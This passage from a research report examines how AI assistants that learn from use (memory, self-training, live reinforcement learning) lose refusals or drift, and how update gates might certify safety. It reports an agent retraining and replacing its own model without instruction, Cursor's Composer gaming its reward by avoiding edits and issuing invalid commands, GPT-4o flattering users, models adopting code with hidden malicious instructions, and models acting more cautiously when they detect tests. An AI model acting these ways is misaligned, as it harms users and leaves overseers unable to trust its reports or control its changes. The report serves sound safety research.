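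Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated a related experiment with 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They gave each model 40 cases with a prepared history of past actions and feedback, which rewarded a shortcut that was wrong for the case at hand. In the ten customer-service cases, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers 0–10% of the time without the history and 90–100% of the time with it. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 0% to 100%.

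Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe answers in 40 cases, though with so few cases its true rate could be as high as about 7%. So this kind of drift is not inevitable for a model that learns through memory. But the same model did poorly when the agent extended its own tools. It reused a tool unsafely in 40% of 25 cases, and it adopted code containing hidden malicious instructions in 86% of 371 cases. Testing a model on one form of learning evidently doesn't show how safe it will be under another.

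Prepared histories may also overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers wrote them to reward the wrong behaviour. They show what a model does after learning that behaviour, but not how often it would learn it in ordinary use.

### Changed weights and workflows

Training can weaken refusals too, even when the material contains nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They tested two models every ten training steps, up to step 200. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent. In another experiment, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions after training on its own failures, and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

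Liu and colleagues report that models also became less honest when they trained on the answers that simulated biased users preferred. This result supports Barez's worry about a CodeBot that learns from user satisfaction, though his example concerned refusals.

The security company Irregular described in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) how a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own underlying model without being instructed to. The company also showed that such retraining can remove a learned refusal.

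Rewriting a scaffold can have the same result without any training. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. The search settled on a seemingly innocent workflow that generated three answers and combined them into one. On harmful requests, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

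### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent about its own memories. Shao and colleagues told it to treat them as references and decide independently. That prompt and a similar safety instruction for the workflow both helped, but neither came close to reversing the harm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results.

| Problem | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
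|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code from the agent with notes | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Shortcuts copied from past successes | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Harmful code from the new workflow | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Extra safety training after self-training did little better. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where the model had started.

A warning worked much better when the danger was in a particular file. For agents using Qwen3-235B, an explicit instruction to check outside code for safety raised the refusal rate for malicious projects from 7% to 69%.

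Another option is to keep refusals in the agent's memory. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's experience and controlled whether it remembered carrying them out or refusing them. Memories of carrying them out made the agent less safe. Memories of refusing them largely stopped the decline, even when the agent also remembered carrying out some of the tasks. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it had started refusing those too, a problem that developers would not detect if they tested only harmful requests.

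*DoppelVet* (2026) describes an update gate that compares each proposed version of an agent with the version it would replace. Over ten generations of updates, agents without the gate accepted at least one harmful change in 47.4% of runs, compared with 0.9% for agents with it. Agents with the gate still kept about 90% of the opportunities for safe updates.

This may not carry over well to other settings. On the researchers' own grid benchmark, DoppelVet distinguished safe from unsafe cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 on retail tasks with tools and 0.77 on an outside benchmark. A gate with those lower scores would either let more harmful changes through or reject more good ones.

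In the ten-generation experiment, agents without the gate became less safe at some point in 30.4% of runs, but were still less safe at the end in only 7.8%. Testing only at the end would have missed most of these declines, as it would have missed Thomson's temporary drop. But agents don't always recover: in the household and web experiments, the decline persisted.

Deleting a harmful memory may not remove its effects, because the agent may already have copied the lesson into a skill or a summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little research on whether a repair lasts once an agent resumes learning. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to let the agent continue learning after a repair and then test it again.

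### Telling lost refusals from new ability

Someone who sends CodeBot harmful requests from outside may see only how often it does the harmful thing. That rate depends on both refusals and ability:

A = (1 − R) × S

Here A is the share of harmful requests that the system carries out, R is the share it refuses, and S is its success rate on the requests it accepts. A is the product of (1 − R) and S, so changes in the two factors compound.

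Suppose that, at release, CodeBot refuses 90% of requests to write an exploit and succeeds at 20% of the rest, so it carries out 2% of all requests. A year later it refuses only 20% and succeeds at 25% of the rest, so it carries out 20%. The share of requests it carries out has grown tenfold, while its success rate on those it attempts has grown by only a quarter. An observer who saw only the outcomes could easily think CodeBot had learned to write exploits during the year, when it already had most of that ability at release.

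The published results allow a rough version of this calculation. In the workflow experiment, the agent succeeded at 85% of the requests it accepted before the change and 88% afterwards. If the success rate had stayed at 85%, the drop in refusals alone would have raised harmful results from 54% to about 80%. That accounts for roughly 26 points of the 29-point rise, and there is little sign of new ability.

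The same calculation doesn't work for the agent with notes, because it accepted too few requests before learning to allow a comparison. Its percentages correspond to 160 requests. Before learning, it accepted one and succeeded at it. Afterwards it accepted 73 and succeeded at 33, or 45% of those it accepted. The rise from 0.6% to 20.6% of all requests therefore doesn't show whether the notes made the agent any better at writing harmful code.

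Even with more data, a success rate calculated only over accepted requests can be a misleading measure of ability. If an agent starts accepting requests it used to refuse, and these are harder or easier than the ones it accepted before, its success rate can change even though its ability hasn't.

In 18–39% of the household cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, depending on the model, the memory restored the agent's ability mainly by fixing the format of its output. The agent had previously failed because its commands were malformed. A test that recorded only harmful outcomes would not have distinguished this gain in ability from a loss of refusals.

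A better test measures ability with refusals out of the way. An evaluator could take an ordinary CodeBot and a copy with its refusals removed, and test each with and without its accumulated experience. Every version should get the same tasks and the same number of attempts. With the invented numbers from above, the results would be:

| Version | Without experience | With experience |
|---|---|---|
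| Ordinary CodeBot | 2% | 20% |
| CodeBot with refusals removed | 20% | 25% |

The bottom row shows that ability rose by five points. The ordinary version's score rises much more, mostly because it refuses less often. If the copy without refusals had instead gone from 2% to 25%, the ability would be new.

This design is easiest to use when learning is stored as text, because the evaluator can give the same notes to both copies. If the weights have changed, the evaluator would have to train the refusals out of the old and new models separately, which could alter what they can do. The evaluator could instead use harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, which a model has less reason to refuse. The evaluator should also record whether the system refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

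The number of attempts matters as much here as it did in the hacking experiments. If evaluators gave CodeBot one attempt at release and an attacker later gives it 16, an ability it already had will look like one it learned after release.

A system could also learn to behave differently during tests. In another thought experiment from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez imagines a model that has learned to associate formal wording and systematic questions with evaluations, and responds to them more cautiously. Its refusal rate would then stay high in the laboratory while falling for ordinary users. Repeating the release test would not reveal this drop, so some test requests need to look like those users send.

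## What has been observed in products that learn from use

Commercial products have real users and run for years, but outsiders can't control the model, the tasks or what the agent may remember, as researchers can in an experiment. Most public information about these products comes from developers' announcements and from a few episodes in which behaviour changed enough for someone to notice.

### What the main products keep

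ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it saved facts mainly when the user asked it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that creates memories from past chats without a request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new version that also revises old entries, so that a trip planned for July becomes one that took place in July. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, dates the release to 4 June 2026. OpenAI doesn't say how often the process runs.

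Anthropic's assistant Claude used to summarise each conversation after it ended. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported on 25 August 2026 that Claude had switched to adding to its memory during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the memory consists of short files that users can read, edit or delete. It is on by default for individual users, including free users.

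Google's Gemini began learning from past conversations in August 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a September comparison, lists memory in Grok and Perplexity too.

| Product | What it keeps | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | facts the user asked it to save, and memories assembled from past chats | during chats and in the background |
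| Claude, including the agent Cowork | short files, one per topic | during conversations |
| Claude Code | notes about a project | while it works |
| Gemini | details and preferences from past chats | "over time" |
| Cursor's Composer, as of March 2026 | weights trained on users' reactions | as often as every five hours |

Only Composer changed its weights as part of this cycle. The others store text, although *Your Year with ChatGPT* says OpenAI may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. Memories saved about one user can therefore contribute to a later release for all users. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's memory announcement mentions skills that the assistant writes for itself.

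Cowork is the closest of these products to a persistent personal agent. It carries out tasks such as building a budget or drafting a report, and it shares its memory with Claude's chat, so a remark in conversation can affect work it does weeks later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that stored information can affect what an agent does as well as what it says. A remembered preference can determine the settings an agent uses with a tool, and a saved login can give it access long after the user meant that access to end.

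Emptying the memory store may not return these products to the tested snapshot. ChatGPT draws on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps as well as saved memories. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete it everywhere it appears, and warns that the deletion can take time to have its full effect.

A new user's assistant may start with memories that another assistant wrote. In March 2026, Google released a tool that moves memories from rival assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which the user pastes in a log that another assistant compiled from months of chats. Google could test Gemini thoroughly with memories Gemini wrote and still not know how it behaves with imported ones.

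### Cursor's training on live use

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the most detailed public account of a product whose weights change through use. Daily Dose of Data Science dates it to March 2026. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its code-completion feature, and then applied it to Composer. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
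2. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including the company's own coding benchmark.
5. If it has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it.

Five hours per cycle is the fastest pace, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints users actually received. The tests in step 4 are an update gate, but the only test they name is for coding. A gate like this could pass a checkpoint that codes as well as the previous one but refuses fewer harmful requests.

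The checkpoints come quickly because the rewards are noisy and training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. A developer who wanted a week of testing between checkpoints would have to accept much slower learning or train on data from an out-of-date version.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. With the new version, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. A simultaneous comparison is good evidence that the new version caused these differences. But Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates, the margins of error, or how many training cycles separated the versions.

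User reactions can also improve without the agent becoming more capable. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it stops attempting the ten riskiest, five of which users would have kept, they keep 75 of 90. The rate rises from 80% to 83%, but users have five fewer useful edits.

Composer at one point learned to avoid edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward. In another case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer tried to use a tool with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting these failures against it.

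Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because a real user who wants working code is harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That is plausible when the code doesn't run, but much less reassuring when the user likes the bad behaviour. Someone who wants help with an attack, for example, would like a CodeBot that had stopped refusing. For the clarifying questions, the account credits Cursor's monitoring, not users' complaints. It doesn't include how long either problem lasted.

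Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that Cursor was now called Grok Build. It isn't clear whether the live training continues.

### Tay, a flattering GPT-4o and the goblins

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within 24 hours users had got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The problem was obvious without testing because the posts were public and people shared them widely. Microsoft had apologised by 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

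Tay only partly fits its reputation as the standard example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Neowin noted that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and some of the worst posts came about this way. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, and a test before release could have found the problem. It is unknown how many of the other posts reflected something Tay had learned.

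The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 was an ordinary release. OpenAI had trained a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: it had become clear that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night.
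- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new model had passed its tests with generally good scores, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no test for flattery, and it released the model. OpenAI now thinks that the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Several other changes, including one to how the model used memory, may have contributed. OpenAI also saw stored memories make the flattery worse for some users, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

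A product that learned directly from approval could develop the same fault, and its developer would have less time to catch it. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to recognise the problem. In that time, a developer working at Cursor's fastest pace could release nine more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before. The developer would then have to work out which earlier version was free of the fault.

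OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which took months to explain. The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue it until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often.

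OpenAI then found that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. A reward meant to encourage the personality had been favouring answers that mentioned creatures.

The other third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers to users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded. OpenAI also reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more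 often than GPT-5.4 had.

Again, none of this was learning in use, because the habit grew from one release to the next.

OpenAI also had advantages in both investigations that it would lack with a system that learns from use. Each change arrived with a dated release, millions of people used the same model, and the company could compare the new model with a saved earlier version. If one person's ChatGPT became more flattering because of its saved memories about them, fewer people would be affected, and OpenAI would have no release date to start from and no large group of users with the same complaint.

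All three episodes became public because the behaviour was conspicuous. Users notice abuse, flattery and mentions of goblins. They would have little reason to complain about a coding assistant that had become better at finding exploitable flaws, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often capabilities drift.

### No published record of one assistant over time

No developer appears to have published results from testing one deployed assistant repeatedly over months with its memory intact. Such tests would provide the most direct evidence of capability drift.

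The closest available evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between the 2025 and 2026 versions, recall of facts about a user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and keeping up with the passage of time, which Windows Report calls long-term accuracy, from 52.2% to 75.1%. These numbers compare two designs of the memory system, so they don't show whether any one person's ChatGPT improved or got worse over its first year. That question matters because some agents in the laboratory peaked early and then declined.

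Privacy is one obstacle to testing these systems. A memory store built up over a year can contain details about a person's work, travel, family and health, and an evaluator can't run tests on it without exposing some of them. Made-up histories avoid this problem but may not resemble what real use produces.

There is also no single system to test, because ChatGPT can have a different memory for each of the hundreds of millions of users that *Dreaming* refers to. A test with a few hundred volunteers could measure the average change in a group like theirs, but it would probably miss a rare history of use that leads to dangerous behaviour.

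The third obstacle is that changes often leave no usable record. OpenAI says the details ChatGPT keeps from past chats can change as it updates what is helpful to remember. Users see a summary of these details, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that they can't see all of them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Someone investigating a strange answer from months earlier often couldn't reconstruct what the assistant remembered at the time. Research has not solved this problem. Ding and colleagues found that the literature concentrates on storing and retrieving memories and gives less attention to auditing them or undoing their effects.

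The last obstacle looks the easiest to remove. Claude's memory files are readable, so a willing user could save a copy every month and later test the assistant with each one. If the model stayed the same, this would give a partial record of how one user's assistant changed over time.

### When everything changes at once

The model behind a product rarely stays the same for long. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it had trained on harder tasks with new methods, and called it a substantial improvement on Composer 2. A customer whose results improved that spring could not have told how much of the improvement came from the new training and how much from learning from use.

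Users may not know that an assistant has changed. *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* (Jalloh, 2026) found that all three assistants gained features in the second half of November 2026 without an in-app notice. Claude could now send files to connected apps. ChatGPT gained a control for how much effort the model puts into an answer, beside a menu that lists the current model only as "Latest". Either change could alter what the assistant manages to do, even if it has learned nothing.

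Programmers also change as they use an assistant. They learn which requests work, which can make an unchanged system look as if it has learned. They may also give it harder jobs as they come to trust it, and this can make an improving system look as if it has stalled.

Suppose CodeBot completes 60% of one customer's jobs in January and 75% in June. In between, the developer replaced the model and added a documentation search tool, and the programmers got better at describing what they wanted. The company's records show the 15-point gain but not how much of it came from each cause. To measure memory's contribution, someone would have to rerun the June jobs on the June version with an empty memory store, as Continual Learning Bench does with its agents. If that copy completed 72%, memory would account for three points, and the other twelve would come from the new model, the new tool and the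 users in unknown proportions.

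## What theory can guarantee about a learning process

Even if users saved a copy of their assistant's memory every month, the copies would show only how those assistants had changed so far. A developer who wants to promise that every user's assistant will stay safe has to reason about the update rule.

### Two claims about safety

Let z be everything that determines a system's behaviour at one moment: its weights, its stored state and, if the system can revise it, its update rule. Let h(z) be the share of users' requests on which a system in state z does harm, and τ the largest share the developer will accept. A test before release can support the claim that the snapshot z₀ is safe:

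h(z₀) ≤ τ

The claim about learning covers every state that the system could reach from z₀ through some series of experiences. If R is the set of those states, the claim is:

h(z) ≤ τ for every z in R

R is too large to test one state at a time. Even if CodeBot learned only from whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions, 200 suggestions could produce 2²⁰⁰ different histories, a number with 61 digits. A proof by induction avoids testing each state. If the snapshot is safe, and no update can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, then every state in R is safe, though the second condition is hard to prove.

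One harmful history is enough to disprove the claim about R, but no number of harmless ones can prove it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a similar asymmetry for a gatekeeper that reads programs and approves one only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Running a program will eventually expose any forbidden action it takes, but no checking procedure can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A developer could write an update rule the same way, so the limit applies to update rules too.

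This result covers the worst case, and Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are not typical. A gatekeeper can still avoid approving anything unsafe if it also rejects some safe programs. Developers can also choose an update rule that is easy to reason about.

### Proof before each change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the possible environments and the reward to maximise. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

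u(switch now) > u(keep the current code)

where u is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. Keeping the current code leaves open every rewrite that the search might find later, so the machine must prove that switching beats waiting. Schmidhuber's theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite is the best available in this sense.

Nobody can write such axioms for a language-model agent. The axioms would have to describe how programmers react to CodeBot's suggestions, at least as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one. The proof would then have to show how changing billions of weights affects those reactions. Even consistent axioms can lead to valid proofs in favour of harmful changes if they misdescribe the users.

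The theorem's guarantee also applies to expected reward, which may differ from safety. The machine could delete its refusals if it proved that doing so would raise its expected reward. Schmidhuber notes that if the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may also delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. An evaluator would record a severe loss of capability even though the change was an improvement by the machine's own measure.

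### A statistical test before each change

*Seldonian algorithms*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the proof with a test that has a known error rate. The user chooses a measure g of unsafe behaviour, on which anything above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and alg(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters:

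1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a candidate to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a deliberately strict limit.
3. On the second part, measure the candidate's average harm and calculate an upper bound that the true average exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the upper bound is acceptable. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

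For a deployed system that continues to learn, "No Solution Found" would mean keeping the current version. The method treats this outcome as safe, but it is safe only if the current version is still safe for the way people now use it.

*High-confidence policy improvement*, a method from 2015, uses records of the old version to estimate how a new version would have performed. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new version would be more likely to take. The method works badly for long texts. If the new version is 1% more likely to choose each of the 1,000 words in an answer, that answer gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a single record can dominate the estimate.

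Both methods assume that the test data resemble later use. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) explicitly makes a version of this assumption in its basic setting, where the mix of user tasks doesn't depend on the agent. That is doubtful for a real product, since a CodeBot that got better at finding vulnerabilities would attract more people who want to find them. The harm score that Chittepu and colleagues used also comes from a trained model, so the guarantee covers only harms that model can detect. The limit applies to average harm, so one catastrophic answer in a million would barely change the average.

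A low error rate also doesn't mean that few of the accepted updates are harmful. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 updates and 900 of them are harmful. A gate that accepts 1% of the harmful updates and half of the good ones lets through 9 harmful and 50 good, so about 15% of what it accepts is harmful.

### The cost of testing every update

Errors accumulate over a series of updates. If a gate has a 1% chance of accepting each of 200 unsafe updates, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 40 of the 200 updates are unsafe, the chance is still 33%. At Cursor's fastest pace, 200 updates would take six weeks.

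Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set an error budget for the system's whole life. One way to spend a 5% budget is to allow update number i an error rate of

αᵢ = 0.05 / (i(i + 1))

Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the rates are added up, and the total after n updates is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5% even if the errors are not independent.

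The price is a longer test each time. Suppose the gate accepts an update only if the measured rate of harm is at least 5 percentage points below the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, an unsafe update passes a test of n tasks with probability at most exp(−2n × 0.05²). Setting this equal to αᵢ gives

n = ln(1/αᵢ) / (2 × 0.05²)

| Update | Permitted error rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 740 |
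| 10 | 0.045% | 1,540 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 2,170 |
| 200 | 0.00012% | 2,720 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 3,360 |

The number of tasks per test grows slowly, but the first 200 updates together need about 466,000 tasks. A developer who knew in advance that there would be exactly 200 updates could divide the budget equally among them and use about 332,000 tasks.

Tests of these sizes only protect against accepting bad updates. At update 200, an update whose true rate of harm is exactly 5 points below the limit would pass a test of 2,720 tasks only about half the time. With about 5,400 tasks, it would pass 90% of the time. Reducing the margin from 5 points to 1 would raise the 2,720 tasks to 68,000, or 25 times as many.

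In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it kept any change that passed a quick screening, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With a lifetime error budget, no run accepted such a change, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Limiting each test to a 5% error rate also prevented every error and needed fewer evaluations than the lifetime budget. In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the system ended up slightly worse because it also rejected a larger number of useful changes. A lifetime budget is therefore most valuable when a single bad update would do serious harm.

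*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies an error budget to coding agents, using tests that stay valid no matter when the gate checks the results. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent with a GPT model solved 34, compared with 29 for a control in which the added mechanisms did nothing. An agent with GLM 5.2 solved 28, compared with 24 for its control. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the differences. Wu and colleagues also point out that the project does not prove that the whole arrangement is safe when the agent's own changes alter the tasks it meets.

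A gate without a margin for error gives a much weaker guarantee. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a network that can grow new parts while in service and adopts a changed version only if it outscores the current one on recent held-out data. Using recent data helps when users' needs shift. But Xie's conclusion that the model in service "can only improve or stay" holds only for measured scores, because a worse version can sometimes score higher by luck.

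### Why the gate needs new tasks

The calculation assumes that each candidate exists before the gate draws its test tasks. If all 200 candidates existed beforehand, the gate could test them all on one set of tasks. In a learning system, however, the second candidate depends on how the first one did. At the extreme, the system sees the tasks and memorises the right responses. It then passes every time, however badly it behaves elsewhere, and the permitted error rate of about one in a million no longer holds. Wu and colleagues allow repeated random draws from a fixed pool of tasks, but their guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

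Hidden tasks leak information too, though more slowly. Each decision to accept or reject reveals one bit about the tasks, and over 200 updates these decisions could steer the system to any of about 2²⁰⁰ candidates. Covering all of them with a total error rate of 5% takes

n = (200 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 28,300 tasks

One set of that size could serve for all 200 updates, avoiding the need for 466,000 new tasks. But this works only if the system learns nothing about the tasks except the decisions. If it also sees its scores or error messages, the guarantee fails again.

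### Limiting what the system can become

A developer can also restrict in advance what the system may become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure the range of possibilities by *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide three points on a page into any two groups, as long as the points are not in a row. No arrangement of four points allows this, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. A family with infinite VC dimension can fit random labels on sets of examples of any size, so a good fit does not guarantee good performance on new cases.

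Let G be the set of predictors that an agent could reach by following its rule for changing itself. Wang and colleagues prove that enough examples will bring the agent close to the best predictor in G, whatever the data, if and only if G has a finite VC dimension. Their example is an agent that fits curves to data and adds a more complex term whenever this seems to help. If nothing stops it, the agent ends up with curves that can fit any data.

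One proposal is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. The change must reduce the error on validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family whose VC dimension the developer capped beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the agent starts at 30% error, the best possible is 10% and each change must gain at least one percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes. The developer can reuse the same validation data for each decision because the statistical bound covers the whole family from the start.

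For language-model agents, the family is usually too large. A CodeBot with fixed weights that loads up to 25 kilobytes of notes has about 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of notes. By the same calculation as for the 200 decisions, it would require about 28 million test tasks. If the weights can change too, the number of tasks required is far higher. It grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so a dimension of one billion would require hundreds of billions of tasks for a 5-point margin.

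The theorem also assumes independent examples from a distribution that never changes, which ordinary use doesn't provide. According to Wang and colleagues, finding a workable measure of capacity for an agent that changes several of its parts at once is an open problem. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates, which Wu and colleagues assume too.

An agent that fails the condition can still do well, because large neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts. The condition also doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent with a capped range could learn very reliably to please users who want harmful code.

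### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far training can move each weight. To save space, developers often store a weight as one of 16 codes, which a shared scale converts into a number. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.10, so training can move a weight from 0.10 to 0.13 and rounding it again still gives the original code. The update is stored in a separate file, so removing it restores the released model exactly.

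This works very well as a guarantee about the file. In two runs with a model of 8 billion parameters, the researchers made a new file from the updated weights after every second task. All 6.9 billion weights under the limit rounded back to their stored codes at each of six checks. When a smaller model learned six tasks without any new file, one weight out of 1.4 billion moved outside its range. The models also learned between 83% and 99% of the facts in a test collection.

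A certificate for the released file would therefore still be correct about the file, and about the model an operator restores by removing the update. It would not cover the updated model's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it would. In one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, although the file had not changed.

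Even a model that no longer works can have every weight within its permitted range. After one training run went wrong, the researchers moved every weight back inside its range. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still about 2 million, compared with 11 to 29 for a released model. Small changes to billions of weights can together change a system completely. To certify behaviour, the method would have to prove that no permitted combination of changes could push h above τ, and it does not.

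The room for learning also runs out. Restoring it means issuing a new file, which would need a certificate of its own.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

If a developer can't guarantee every reachable state, it could still try to predict where each system is heading. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of two obstacles known from the study of dynamical systems. One is *sensitive dependence*, in which a tiny difference d between two systems grows exponentially:

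d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

If the difference doubled with every session, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 10 sessions. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, states it settles into and tends to stay in. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on where it starts. Runs that all start in one region reveal nothing about the other patterns. An assistant with memory could behave similarly, because its existing notes influence what it retrieves and what it writes next.

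Suppose a developer simulates 300 histories of use and all of them end well. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of histories end badly, but that could still be a million people in a product with 100 million users. The calculation assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones, and an attacker could look for the rare histories that end badly.

Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in AI assistants. The simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds and then suddenly started granting unreasonable refunds, but a sudden change alone doesn't demonstrate sensitive dependence. Researchers would need to show that runs with nearly identical histories end up far apart.

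Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing update rules that are *contractive*, so that differences shrink instead of growing:

distance between U(z, e) and U(z′, e) ≤ c × distance between z and z′, with c < 1

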